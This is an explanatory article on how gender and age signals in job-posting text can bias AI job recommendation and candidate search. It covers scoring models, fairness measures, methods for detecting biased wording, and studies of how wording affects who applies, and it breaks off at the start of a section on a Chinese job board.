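# Gender and age bias from job-posting text in AI job recommendation and candidate search

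## How job postings feed recommendation and candidate search

Online job platforms rank vacancies for job seekers and candidates for employers. Both rankings depend partly on job postings, the full published text of vacancies, including their titles and descriptions. This text can carry signals about gender and age. An employer may openly ask for a woman or a "young colleague", or may use a word such as "competitive", which is a weaker signal that fits a common stereotype of men. Posting text leads to gender or age bias when such signals change which vacancies a person sees, or which candidates a recruiter sees, and do so differently for women and men or for older and younger workers.

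The bias can enter through job recommendation, which ranks postings for a job seeker, or through candidate search, which ranks people for a recruiter. The search uses either a query the recruiter types or the text of a posting.

### One posting, two directions

Suppose a company advertises a job for a regional sales manager. The posting lists five years of sales experience as a requirement and describes the right person as "competitive" and "decisive".

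In job recommendation, the platform compares this posting with each job seeker's profile. *Recommending Dream Jobs in a Biased Real World* (Fawaz, 2019) described how the professional network LinkedIn did this for its list of suggested jobs. A model estimated the probability that a member would apply to each job, and the member saw the jobs in order of that probability. The sales posting therefore competes with other postings for a place near the top of one person's list.

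Candidate search ranks people for a job. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a model at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, that scores CVs against a posting and gives the recruiter the 100 best matches from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The job site Indeed tells employers that its Talent Scout tool can show them profiles that match their job description. Recruiters can also write their own query, with a job title, keywords and filters for education or location. The posting then affects the ranking only through the words the recruiter takes from it.

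*EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment software, has separate tasks for ranking jobs for a candidate and ranking candidates for a job. A posting's wording can affect these two rankings differently. If the word "competitive" lowers a sales posting's score by the same amount for everyone, the posting moves down every person's list of recommended jobs, but the order of candidates for that job stays the same. The gender mix at the top of the candidate list changes only if the wording moves some people's scores more than others'.

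Job recommendation and candidate search both run in stages. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) divides the process into turning a request into structured requirements, retrieving possible matches, removing those that fail fixed conditions, and ranking the rest. An early mistake limits every later stage, since a ranking model cannot promote a person whom the retrieval stage left out. LinkedIn's search for jobs and people follows this pattern. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the retrieval stage picks up to 1,000 results from as many as 1.3 billion documents, and the ranking stage reorders the top 250. LinkedIn also uses a language model to cut job descriptions to roughly a tenth of their length before ranking. The summary may omit an adjective like "competitive", so the ranking model does not always receive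 the text that applicants read.

### Three sources of information

In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) audited four large Chinese job boards. They describe three sources of information that a platform can use to recommend jobs. The first is the content of postings and profiles. The second is the job seeker's own actions, since a person who applied for one sales job may want similar ones. The third is recruiters' actions, such as whether they viewed, clicked on or downloaded the job seeker's CV.

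When a profile is new, its owner has not yet clicked on or applied for anything, and no recruiter has reacted to it. The first recommendations must therefore come from content-based matching, which compares the content of a posting with that of a profile. Zhang and Kuhn collected a set of recommendations at this point to separate the effect of content from that of user and recruiter behavior.

Content-based matching can still rely heavily on data about human behaviour. Zhang and Kuhn count a model as content-based even if it was trained on earlier users' applications. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a LinkedIn model trained on 4.5 million examples, in half of which a member had applied for the job. Other parts of the same system are trained on candidates' replies to recruiters' messages and on recruiters' contacts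 with applicants. Indeed says that its matching tools use employers' hiring activity as well as their posts.

Records of clicks and applications can have several meanings. Fawaz pointed out that LinkedIn observed clicks and applications only for jobs it had displayed. Zhao and Wei add that people may not apply for a job because they didn't see it, weren't interested, thought they had little chance of getting it, or were a real mismatch. If few women applied for jobs with "competitive" in the text, a model trained on those applications may learn the association, whatever its cause.

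### How a model turns text into a score

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Liu and colleagues use a single model to produce the embeddings of postings, profiles and CVs, each of them 4,096 numbers long. A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

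$$\cos(p,c)=\frac{\sum_i p_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}$$

Here *p* is the embedding of the posting and *c* is the embedding of the candidate's profile. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If each embedding had only two numbers, a posting at (3, 4) and a profile at (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

A platform can compute embeddings in advance, which makes this method fast. The drawback is that it converts the posting and the profile into numbers separately, before comparing them. A cross-encoder takes both texts as one input and returns a score for the pair, so a word in the posting can change how much a word in the CV counts, but it has to run again for every pair. Jobindex uses a cross-encoder for its recommended candidates, while LinkedIn's search system retrieves results with embeddings and runs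 the joint computation only on the short list.

A large language model can also do the scoring. It receives an instruction together with the posting and the profile, and it returns a grade. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, the grade is a whole number from 1 to 10. The method in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026), which runs on a live recruiting platform, uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the grades 1 to 5 and takes their weighted average:

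$$\text{score}=\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\cdot P(k)$$

A candidate with a probability of 0.3 for grade 3, 0.5 for grade 4 and 0.2 for grade 5 would score 3.9, the weighted average. This average can reflect a small effect of wording that rounding to a whole-number grade would hide, and a small effect may be enough to reorder two candidates with close scores. The categories overlap because a language model that takes the posting and profile together works as a cross-encoder, as LinkedIn's ranking model does.

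### Measuring a gap between groups

Bias here means a systematic difference in score, rank or exposure between women and men, or between older and younger people, with the same job-relevant qualifications. Bias from wording is the part of that difference that changes when a posting's wording changes but the job stays the same.

Most platform data come in a cruder form, as counts of who got through. The selection-rate ratio divides the share of one group that the system or the recruiter selects by the share of another, where selection can stand for a place on a list, a click, a message or a job offer:

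$$R=\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{woman})}{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{man})}$$

A value of 1 means parity. In an example from Mujtaba and Mahapatra (2024), *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment*, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%), which gives a ratio of 0.5. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a group's selection rate indicates adverse impact if it is less than 0.8 times the rate of the group with the highest rate. Kaya and Bogers treat this threshold as an American rule of thumb that may not suit the European Union.

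The plain ratio takes no account of qualifications. Suppose that a database holds 1,000 women and 1,000 men, that 50 of the women and 100 of the men have the sales experience in the posting, and that the system selects 10 of those women and 20 of those men. The plain ratio is 0.5, well under four-fifths. Among qualified people, though, both rates are 20%. The conditional version of the ratio makes this correction by restricting both rates to a set of qualified candidates, which Kaya and Bogers call *Q*:

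$$R_Q=\frac{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{woman},Q)}{P(\text{selected}\mid\text{man},Q)}$$

The conditional ratio depends on who belongs to *Q*. If *Q* contains every CV in the database, the conditional ratio is the same as the plain ratio. If membership requires a credential that women have had less chance to obtain, the ratio can look equal even though the definition of *Q* disproportionately excludes women.

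In a paired-profile audit, investigators submit profiles that are identical except for one trait and compare the results, so they don't have to judge qualifications afterward. Zhang and Kuhn built pairs with the same education, experience, current job and desired job, which differed only in declared gender and a matching first name, and published both profiles at the same time. Any consistent difference in the recommendations must come from the platform's use of gender or the name.

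The CVs in each pair also need identical wording. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) tests how language models judge CVs. Its male versions use adjectives such as "decisive" and its female versions use adjectives such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women this way. This is realistic, but a direct comparison of the two versions can't separate the effect of the candidate's gender from that of the CV's style, so the study has to test the wording separately.

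Age is harder to isolate than gender because a believable change of age usually requires changing the rest of the career too. Zhang and Kuhn also created younger and older profiles. The younger workers had graduated in 2017 and had three years of experience, while the older ones had graduated in 2007 and had thirteen. Zhang and Kuhn had to adjust current wages as well. A gap between two such profiles could reflect either age or the ten extra years of work.

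### When wording can treat people differently

None of these measures alone shows that wording caused a gap. If women make up a small part of the list for the regional sales job, the cause could be that few women in the database have worked in sales, that the model gives women lower scores under any wording, that it learned from recruiters who contacted mostly men, or that the posting uses the word "competitive". The selection-rate ratio would be the same in each case. Even a paired-profile audit shows only that the candidate's gender affects the results for the postings as currently worded.

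Inside a model, a posting's wording can lead to different scores for a woman and a man with otherwise identical profiles only if the model has some signal of their gender. If every sign of gender is removed from both profiles, the model receives the same input for each and must return the same score. Rewriting the posting will then change both scores by the same amount. The same holds for age.

That signal may be a name or a proxy (information that reveals gender or age indirectly) rather than a gender field. Mujtaba and Mahapatra recount that Amazon's discontinued hiring tool did not use gender as an input but could infer it from the names of all-female or all-male colleges on CVs. A graduation year can similarly reveal age.

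In a test on race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi had language models play job seekers and rate their interest in postings from 1 to 10. When no race was specified, replacing inclusive language with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the rating by 0.73 points. When race was specified, the drop was unequal, at 0.68 points for white job seekers and 1.60 for Black ones.

The condition applies to matched individuals, and results across whole populations can differ. If a new version of the sales posting stresses support for colleagues, it may raise the scores of people whose CVs mention care work. If more of those people are women, the list would contain more women even though the model never identified anyone's gender. Tests with paired profiles would not detect this, because the profiles are identical by design. The wording can also change who decides to apply, which happens outside the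 model.

To isolate the effect of wording inside a model, one can score the same women and the same men against two versions of a posting, A and B, and subtract the men's change from the women's:

$$D=(W_B-W_A)-(M_B-M_A)$$

*W* and *M* are the average scores of women and men. *D* subtracts the change in men's average from the change in women's, which removes any change that both groups share and any fixed advantage that one group has under both versions. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's gender test, six language models acting as recruiters scored candidates against two kinds of posting. One used agentic wording (words about competition and dominance), and the other used communal wording (words about cooperation and care). Women's average was 0.82 points higher with communal wording than with agentic wording, and men's was 0.26 points higher, so *D* is 0.56.

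The significance tests behind the 0.56 compare the two wordings within each gender. A significant change for women and a non-significant one for men do not prove that the two changes differ. The job titles varied along with the wording, from regional director to patient care coordinator, so part of the 0.56 may come from the occupation rather than the wording. *D* also does not show which version is fair. Women scored 0.13 points below men under the agentic postings and 0.42 above them under the communal ones, so the agentic postings are closer to fair if equal scores are the standard.

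The same calculation works for older and younger candidates. It also helps when their experience differs, because a fixed bonus for ten more years of experience cancels out. It does not help if the wording itself concerns experience. If an employer adds "junior" to a posting and the model lowers an older candidate's score, the cause may be the candidate's age or their thirteen years of work, and *D* would be the same either way.

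## Gender and age signals in posting text, and how they are detected

"Competitive" and "junior" are fairly subtle signals, but employers also use much more explicit ones, such as asking for a man or a young person. Software detects these requests more easily than words that only fit a stereotype. The table sorts the signals from explicit to subtle.

| Signal | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit request | a "male" prison guard | "we prefer a young colleague" |
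| Job title | *medewerkster*, the female form of the Dutch word for "employee" | a "starter" for an online marketing job |
| Coded wording | "dominant", "understanding" | "digital native", "energetic person" |
| Condition of the job | night shifts, frequent travel, flexible hours | "no more than 7 years" of experience |

American newspapers once routinely printed jobs for men and jobs for women in separate columns. The practice had ended by 1973, according to *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011). Explicit requests about age have lasted longer. In *Regex in a Time of Deep Learning*, Pillar, Poelmans and Larson (2022) studied Dutch postings from 2014. One gave an "age range 20 - 25 years", but another stated "a big preference for 45 +", so these requests do not always favor the young.

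Job titles can signal gender through their grammatical form. In *Context-Aware Discrimination Detection in Job Vacancies using Computational Language Models*, Vethman, Adhikari and colleagues (2022) found Dutch postings that used only the female form of a title, and others with titles ending in "-man", such as *timmerman* (carpenter), which some readers take as neutral. In French postings, Lipovsky found that employers mostly keep a masculine title and add "H/F", for *homme/femme*. Only a third of the postings were fully gender-inclusive. A title's grammatical form can also affect how a model matches it with titles on a CV.

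Coded wording suggests a gender or age group through stereotypes, without naming the group. Gaucher and colleagues contrast an employer who wants someone to "analyze markets" with one who emphasizes "understanding markets". The duties are similar, but "analyze" fits a stereotype of men and "understanding" a stereotype of women. For age, *Stereotypes of older workers and perceived ageism in job ads* (Burn, Firoozi and colleagues, 2023) took the phrases "digital native" and "energetic person" from warnings by AARP, an American organization for older people.

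Conditions are the hardest signals to classify because they describe the job itself. Burn and colleagues cite a US posting for a lawyer with "3 to 7 years (no more than 7 years)" of experience, which shuts out many older lawyers without mentioning age. Some Dutch employers offered work that would fit around a class schedule. Hours and travel can matter for gender, since women tend to prefer flexible jobs with shorter commutes, according to research cited by Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*

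### How common the signals are

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi examined 332,044 English-language postings that were active on India's government job site, the National Career Services portal, between July 2020 and November 2022. They found an explicit gender preference in 1.93% of postings; 0.92% asked for men and 1.01% for women. Employers were more likely to want men in construction and repair, and women in personal care and education. A posting counted as a request for men if it contained the word "male" but not "female", and the reverse for women. This rule misses a request for a "salesman", and it wrongly counts a posting for a nurse on a male ward as a request for men.

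The best figures on age come from the Netherlands. Vethman and colleagues report that automated searches of postings from 2017, 2018 and 2019 found explicit age discrimination in at least 0.16% to 0.24% of them, or thousands of postings a year. The searches were conservative, and a manual check of 4,598 postings in 2019 suggested that there were probably three times as many cases. This multiplier is rough because, at the lower-bound rates, a random sample of that size would contain only 7 to 11 cases.

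These figures do not show that gender requests are more common than age requests, because the countries and the search rules differ. The Indian figure also comes from only one portal, whose postings are mostly for service jobs.

Coded wording is far more common than explicit requests for a particular gender or age. For *Hiring in the Digital Society*, Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir (2026) had people code nearly 6,000 sentences from English-language postings in the Netherlands. They marked 27.2% as emphasizing warmth (a focus on people and community) and 46.5% as emphasizing competence (a focus on tasks and results). Both traits feature in gender and age stereotypes. One sentence can be enough to identify an explicit request, but a sentence about teamwork is not evidence of bias by itself, so a detector of coded wording has to measure how much of it a posting contains.

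### Counting words from a list

Gaucher and colleagues coded more than 4,000 postings for words that fit stereotypes of men or women, and their word lists are now commonly used to check new postings. Université de Sherbrooke's *Sample Gendered Words* includes many of these words. The masculine words include "decisive", "analy\*", "compet\*" and "lead\*", and the feminine words include "support\*", "understand\*" and "respon\*". An asterisk stands for any ending, so "compet\*" covers "competitive" and "competence".

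Dikshit, Bouamor and Habash (2024), in *Investigating Gender Bias in STEM Job Advertisements*, describe a simple rule for using the lists. A posting is agentic if it has more masculine than feminine words, communal if it has fewer, and balanced if the numbers are equal. To compare postings of different lengths, one can turn the rule into a score per 100 words:

$$S=100\times\frac{M-F}{N}$$

*M* is the number of masculine words, *F* the number of feminine words and *N* the total number of words. A short version of the regional sales posting might read:

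> We seek a competitive, decisive manager to lead our regional sales team. You will analyze markets, support colleagues and take responsibility for pricing. We offer a competitive salary.

The masculine words are "competitive" (twice), "decisive", "lead" and "analyze", so *M* is 5. The feminine words are "support" and "responsibility", so *F* is 2. The posting has 28 words, which gives a score of 100 × 3/28, or 10.7, and the label "agentic".

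Two of the seven matches are doubtful. "Competitive salary" describes the pay, and Dikshit and colleagues give "competitive remuneration" as an example of the same problem. "Responsibility for pricing" is a duty with no obvious link to care or cooperation. The stem "respon\*" would also match the heading "Responsibilities", which appears in many postings.

An employer can also easily change the score without changing much else in the posting. Replacing "lead" with "run" and "analyze markets" with "understand markets" brings both counts to 3 and lowers the score to 0. The posting is then classed as "balanced", although the employer is still asking for a competitive, decisive manager.

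Gender Decoder, a free online tool, works in much the same way. The University of Oregon describes the tool's analysis as mainly a count of masculine and feminine words. The two lists may not be equally informative, though subtracting one count from the other assumes they are. In the original research, Gaucher and colleagues found more masculine words in postings for male-dominated fields than in those for female-dominated fields, but no difference in feminine words. Lowering a score by adding feminine words is therefore not equivalent to lowering it by removing masculine words.

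Some methods give more weight to words more strongly linked to one gender. This helps with words that are only weakly linked, but "competitive" still gets the same weight in "competitive salary" as in "competitive manager".

Dikshit and colleagues tried to capture context by comparing whole sentences. They turned sentences from 6,031 academic science and engineering postings into embeddings and used an algorithm to sort them into three groups, but they relied on the Gaucher lists to name the groups. The "agentic" group had the highest share of masculine words (5.38%) and the "communal" group the highest share of feminine words (3.81%), though the groups overlapped. The match with the lists shows that the algorithm grouped sentences with related vocabulary, but it does not independently test whether the sentences are biased.

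### Patterns and trained models on Dutch postings

Explicit requests need a different kind of detector. Dutch authorities and job sites want to find illegal postings without reading millions of ads, so the detector's precision and recall both matter. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are discriminatory, and recall is the share of discriminatory sentences that the detector flags.

The simplest detector is a "forbidden list" of words such as "male", "woman" and "boy". Vethman and colleagues had five experts from the Dutch labor inspectorate and employment insurance agency judge 5,947 sentences containing such words. The experts strongly suspected discrimination in only 28.8% of them. The share was 60.7% for sentences with "female", 47.1% for "male" and 10.9% for "boy" or "boys". For example, a posting cannot ask for a male prison guard, but it can say that the guard will work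 with male prisoners. The Indian study uses a similar rule, so false alarms may also inflate its 1.93% figure.

A regular expression, or regex, is a search pattern that can include some context. For age, Dutch researchers read many postings, listed keywords, and wrote patterns for the contexts in which each keyword would be discriminatory. One pattern matches "you are a", then up to 30 characters, then "student". It matches "you are a motivated student" but not "you will be responsible for young students". Pillar and colleagues report that such patterns had a precision of 94.5% and a recall of 75.7%.

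The gap in the middle allows for variation but also causes errors, since the same pattern would flag "you are a teacher who enjoys helping students". Precision is still far higher than the 28.8% for gender words, partly because the patterns check the surrounding text and because age requests are more uniform. Of the 7,836 postings flagged for age in 2018, 6,099 contained a request for a "young" candidate.

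Pillar and colleagues then looked at what the patterns missed. Some patterns were too complex to match a short bullet point like "Age up to 27 years" and too narrow to match long sentences that mention age only at the end. Any keyword list is also unlikely to cover wording such as one employer's "it would be just lovely to have a younger soul join us".

Pillar and colleagues trained a language model on 5 million sentences from postings and averaged its word embeddings to represent each sentence by its meaning rather than its exact words. Discriminatory and harmless sentences mostly ended up mixed together. For example, one group of sentences asking for people of a certain age also included one describing the ideal candidate as "never too old to learn". The embeddings also didn't separate a maximum number of years of experience, which can exclude older people, from a minimum. They did separate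 "between 17 and 20 years" from "between 10 and 25 hours per week", but a regex could do that by checking for the word "hours".

Averaging was probably part of the problem, since it makes it harder to tell which word describes the candidate. Vethman and colleagues also got their weakest results from averaged word embeddings. They did better with BERT, a language model that adjusts each word's embedding to the words around it. They trained it on 70% of the sentences that the experts had labeled and tested it on the rest. The trained model gives each sentence a probability of being discriminatory, and the user chooses how high that probability must be to flag the sentence.

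At a recall of 80%, BERT's precision was 75%. If the forbidden list finds 1,000 sentences, of which 288 are discriminatory, an inspector could read all 1,000, or could read only the roughly 307 that BERT flags and find 230 of the 288. This recall covers only sentences that contain a listed word. The labels are also imperfect, since the experts agreed only moderately on a shared set of 600 sentences, and just one expert judged each of the others.

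Vethman and colleagues ran BERT on sentences without the listed words to find requests the list had missed, and read the 100 with the highest probabilities. They strongly suspected discrimination in 37. Of these, 25 had job titles ending in "-man" and 9 used only the female form of a title. Many of the false alarms contained the word "enthusiastic", probably because the training data included requests for "enthusiastic boys" and "enthusiastic girls". BERT also flagged occupations such as nurse and forklift driver, so it had partly learned which jobs men and women usually do.

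Several of these methods have trouble with the sentence "all ages are welcome". A search for "age" or "ages" flags it, although it invites everyone. The designer can add an exception, as the Dutch gender list does for postings open to "male, female or applicants of any gender". But an exception can also make the method miss a real preference. The Indian rule classifies a posting for male warehouse staff and female receptionists as having no gender preference, because it contains both "male" and "female". A trained model could learn to distinguish open invitations from real preferences if people have labeled enough sentences of each kind.

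### Comparing phrases with age stereotypes

Burn and colleagues developed a method for detecting age-coded wording. They began with psychological research on stereotypes of workers in their 50s and 60s, and kept the 17 stereotypes that at least two studies had confirmed, including "less adaptable", "dependable", "less physically able" and "worse with technology".

Next, they built embeddings of words and phrases, each 200 numbers long, from how words occur together in English Wikipedia. They split about 14,000 postings into nearly a million three-word phrases and calculated the cosine similarity between each phrase and each stereotype, on a scale from −1 to 1. For communication skills, "Christmas season near" scored about −0.3 and "interactions excellent phone" about 0.5.

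Unlike a word list, the method can score phrases that nobody thought to include. But a high score means only that a phrase and a stereotype concern the same subject. *Machine Learning and Perceived Age Stereotypes in Job Ads* (Burn, Firoozi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the score does not distinguish positive from negative uses of language. "Training provided for people new to computers" and "must be an expert with computers" could both score high for technology, although the first invites beginners.

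To test whether people see such phrases as ageist, Burn and colleagues wrote job requirements for office assistants, shop workers and security guards. Some used high-scoring language from real postings, some used the AARP phrases, and others were neutral. The researchers recruited US residents online, about 55% of them over 50, and asked them to rate from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree) whether each requirement was "biased against workers over 50".

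The table shows how much more biased each kind of requirement seemed than its neutral counterpart, in points on that scale. The similarity scores are for the office assistant version, and the differences in perceived bias are averages over the three jobs.

| Stereotype | Requirement | Similarity | Added perceived bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | good communication and teamwork | 0.48 | 0.0 |
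| Communication | current jargon and a "dynamic workforce" | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| Physical ability | able to lift 40 pounds | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| Physical ability | "a fit and energetic person" | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| Technology | use of accounting software | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Technology | "a digital native" with a social media background | 0.22 | 2.1 |

People saw bias in the high-scoring phrases about lifting and software, which supports the method. But they saw none in the request for good communication, which had the highest score. One likely reason is that psychologists have found stereotypes of older workers as both better and worse communicators.

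The similarity score was a poor guide to how biased a phrase seemed. For each of the three stereotypes, the AARP phrase had the lower similarity score but the higher perceived bias. Burn and colleagues suggest flagging language that scores near or above their high-scoring phrases. A cut-off of 0.25 would flag a request for Microsoft Excel, which scored 0.27 for technology, but miss "digital native". A cut-off of 0.22 would catch "digital native" but only narrowly exclude a neutral sentence about following a supervisor's instructions, which scored 0.21 for communication. Setting a separate cut-off for each stereotype would help with technology, where all the neutral sentences scored below 0.10.

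The 151 people in the main survey also guessed how an earlier group of 50 had answered, and earned more for accurate guesses. They expected others to see more bias than they reported themselves (2.1 points rather than 1.5 for lifting, and 1.0 rather than 0.5 for software). Burn and colleagues think some people may have been reluctant to call a phrase ageist. The ratings may also be exaggerated, because participants knew the study was about ageist language. A job seeker skimming postings might not notice the same phrases, and the survey did not measure whether anyone would decide not to apply.

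### An age pattern that ran the wrong way

Word lists for gender rely on fairly stable stereotypes. To find out whether the same is true of age, Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir compared 16,135 English-language postings from 19 sectors of the Dutch economy. The postings came from LinkedIn, Indeed and Glassdoor between November 2020 and April 2021. Language models trained on hand-coded sentences estimated the probability that each of 308,583 sentences emphasized warmth or competence.

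The predictions came from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology according to which people tend to see women and older people as warmer but less competent than men and younger people. Postings from sectors with many women or many workers aged 45 and over would therefore be expected to emphasize warmth, and those from sectors with many men or many younger workers to emphasize competence.

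The results for gender largely matched the prediction. Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir reports that postings from male-dominated sectors were 5.5% more likely to emphasize competence and 8.6% less likely to emphasize warmth. Postings from female-dominated sectors were 5.6% less likely to emphasize competence, and they emphasized warmth more than postings from male-dominated sectors but less than those from mixed sectors.

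The age pattern was the reverse of the prediction. Postings from sectors with many older workers were 8.0% more likely to emphasize competence and 7.7% less likely to emphasize warmth. Postings from sectors with many younger workers showed the opposite. All these effects are small, and their confidence intervals imply gaps of only about 1 to 4 percentage points.

One possible explanation is that sectors with older workforces advertise more senior jobs, which require more expertise. Fatah Elrahman Abdulqadir considers this but notes that the sample should cover jobs at all levels. Another is that gender outweighs age, since competence wording was most common in sectors with many older men, and warmth wording in those with many younger women. Restricting the sample to English postings may also matter, because Dutch employers who advertise in English are probably not typical.

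This result makes it hard to decide which words belong on which side of an age word list. A list based on the theory would treat competence words as signals of youth, and so would flag more postings in sectors where many older people work. The 17 stereotypes used by Burn and colleagues pose the same problem because they include both "more productive" and "less productive", and both a warm and a negative personality. The Dutch study measured where competence words appear, not how people react to them, so it does not prove that the words are harmless to older applicants. But it does mean that an age list cannot simply copy the design of the gender lists. Phrases directly linked to youth, such as "digital native", are a safer starting point than general traits.

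### When a coded word states a real requirement

A coded word may simply describe the work. Market analysts have to analyze markets, and some jobs involve heavy lifting. In the example from Gaucher and colleagues, the employer can replace "analyze" with "understand" and still describe much the same duties. "Lift 40 pounds" has no such substitute. In the survey by Burn and colleagues, its neutral counterpart was a requirement to enter bills and keep track of invoices, which is a different task. Some of the perceived bias may therefore come from the lifting itself rather than the wording.

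Burn and colleagues doubt that real requirements explain their results. They argue that the skills their phrases describe differ little between workers under and over 50, and point out that the accounting software they mention has existed for more than 20 years. They also cite their earlier finding that age-stereotyped phrases help predict which employers discriminate against older applicants.

The argument works better for software than for lifting, because the researchers accept that older workers may be less able to lift on average. The link with discrimination helps decide which employers to investigate, but it does not show that a particular requirement is false, since an employer that really needs workers who can lift may also underestimate older applicants.

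A detector that uses only the posting's text cannot determine whether the job involves what the posting requires. If a posting for an office job requires someone to "lift 40 pounds", that sentence gets the same score whether the job involves moving boxes of paper every day or no lifting at all.

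## How wording changes who applies, and what systems learn from it

Job seekers who read "lift 40 pounds" in a posting for an office job have to decide whether to apply without knowing how much lifting the job involves. If the phrase puts off more older people than younger people, the employer gets a younger set of applicants. On a platform that learns from applications, the effect can also spread to other employers' postings.

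When people apply to a posting, the platform stores each application as an example of a good match. Training then adjusts the model to give similar pairs of postings and profiles higher scores. When another employer publishes a posting with similar wording, the model ranks it higher for people who resemble the earlier applicants. This can favor one gender or age group even if the model has no rule about either. If most of the earlier applicants were men, for example, details that are more common in men's profiles, such as certain past job titles, become signs of a good match for such postings.

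How much this matters depends on how strongly wording affects applications. The evidence on gender is mixed, and very few studies cover age.

### Gender-coded wording in the laboratory and the field

Gaucher and colleagues, whose word lists many detectors use, also ran laboratory experiments. They showed people postings with masculine or feminine wording and asked how far they agreed with statements such as "I think I could enjoy this job". Women found the jobs more appealing with feminine wording, in both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. Men found them more appealing with masculine wording, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to a passage from the paper that the recruitment trade site ERE quotes.

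Real applicants have to weigh pay, location and the time an application takes, which people rating a job's appeal don't have to do. Castilla and Rho (2023), in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, tested whether the effect of wording appears in real behavior and found it negligible.

Castilla and Rho's larger study covered 296,000 US postings and 487,000 job seekers over two years. They scored each posting for feminine wording and looked at who contacted the recruiter. A posting that scored one standard deviation higher had a 0.3% higher probability of an inquiry from a woman compared with a man, according to MIT Sloan's *Altering gendered language in job postings doesn’t help attract more women*. A posting that would otherwise draw 1,000 inquiries from women would draw about three more.

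Castilla and Rho also ran an experiment in which they offered 2,500 people a part-time job as a research project assistant. About 1,500 clicked a link to learn more, and each saw one of three versions of the posting. The feminine version had words like "supportive" and "sensitive", the masculine version had words like "assertive" and "outspoken", and the neutral version had neither. The recruiter was named John, named Jennifer or left unnamed. Neither the wording nor the recruiter's gender had a statistically significant effect on how likely women were to apply.

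The experiment is weaker evidence of no effect than the larger study. If half of the 1,500 participants were women, about 250 women saw each version, and the margin of error on the difference between two versions could be as large as 9 percentage points. All the participants had also shown interest before they saw the wording, and they came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, according to MIT Sloan's *Gendered Language in Job Postings Has Little Effect on Applicant Behavior*. The larger study is far more precise, but Castilla and Rho did not control the wording. It also averages over many kinds of job, which could hide a larger effect in some.

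He and Kang (2025), in *Debiasing job ads by replacing masculine language increases gender diversity*, reached the opposite conclusion. UCLA Anderson Review reports that women made up 41% of applicants for postings with less masculine wording than average and 34% for those with more. This gap is much larger than Castilla and Rho's estimate, but some of it probably reflects the jobs themselves, since postings in male-dominated fields contain more masculine words and would attract more men however they were worded.

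He and Kang also edited a real posting to deal with this problem. A Canadian investment firm let them change its monthly posting for an entry-level job that had long attracted mostly men, and they examined more than 3,000 applicants from September 2015 to October 2019. This is direct evidence on real applications, but a monthly posting could have run only about 50 times in that period, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of applicants.

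The two findings are compatible if wording matters in some male-dominated jobs but makes little difference on average. The effect may also vary among women. *Removing masculine defaults in the hiring process* (Cheryan and Muragishi, 2025), a commentary on the work, calls for research on different subgroups of women and men. The laboratory effect has not held up as a general rule about applications. An employer in a male-dominated field has some reason to expect a benefit from removing masculine words, but an average employer has little.

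### Job titles, photographs and working conditions

The grammatical form of a job title may matter more than adjectives in the text. Job seekers often see the title before they decide whether to open the posting. *The Gender of Opportunity* (Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle, 2026) reports a field experiment on a large German job platform in which job titles were changed from the masculine form, which German employers traditionally use for everyone, to a gender-fair form. Women's applications for business and management jobs rose by roughly 50%, and men's did not fall. Women also clicked on the postings more often, so the title had an effect before they read the description.

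If a posting attracted 60 men and 40 women, a 50% rise in the number of women would bring it to 60 and increase their share of applicants from 40% to 50%. The 50% rise is for one field of work, and other fields may respond differently.

Results from Latin America were more mixed. Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023), in *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, randomly assigned gender-neutral Spanish to some postings on a technology job platform, and these attracted more women. An earlier version, *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?*, reported that women's share of applicants rose for non-remote jobs in fields that already had a fair number of women, while other jobs had similar numbers with either wording.

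Del Carpio and Fujiwara also studied spillovers between postings. If a woman applies for a job with neutral wording instead of another job on the same site, one posting gains an applicant and the other loses one. Comparing the two would then overstate the effect of every employer switching to neutral wording.

Pictures can send a similar signal. The literature review in *Help Really Wanted?* (Burn, Firoozi and colleagues, 2023) cites Delfino's finding that a photograph of a male worker made women less likely to apply and had no effect on men.

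Some wording attracts women because it describes a real benefit. *Language in job advertisements and the reproduction of labor force gender* examined how UK job postings and workforces influence each other. Ads for workforces with more women tend to mention flexible hours and family-friendly policies, which tend to appeal more to women than to men, according to Lancaster University's *How job ads shape gender and racial segregation in the UK workforce*. Gender segregation can therefore reinforce itself without any recommendation system. A platform that learns from the resulting applications would add a second feedback loop.

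### What happened when a board removed explicit requests

Explicit gender requests leave less room for interpretation than coded words. In *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, Kuhn and Shen (2021) studied a Chinese job board that removed the field for stating a preferred gender from its whole site, so the change did not depend on which employers wanted to be more inclusive.

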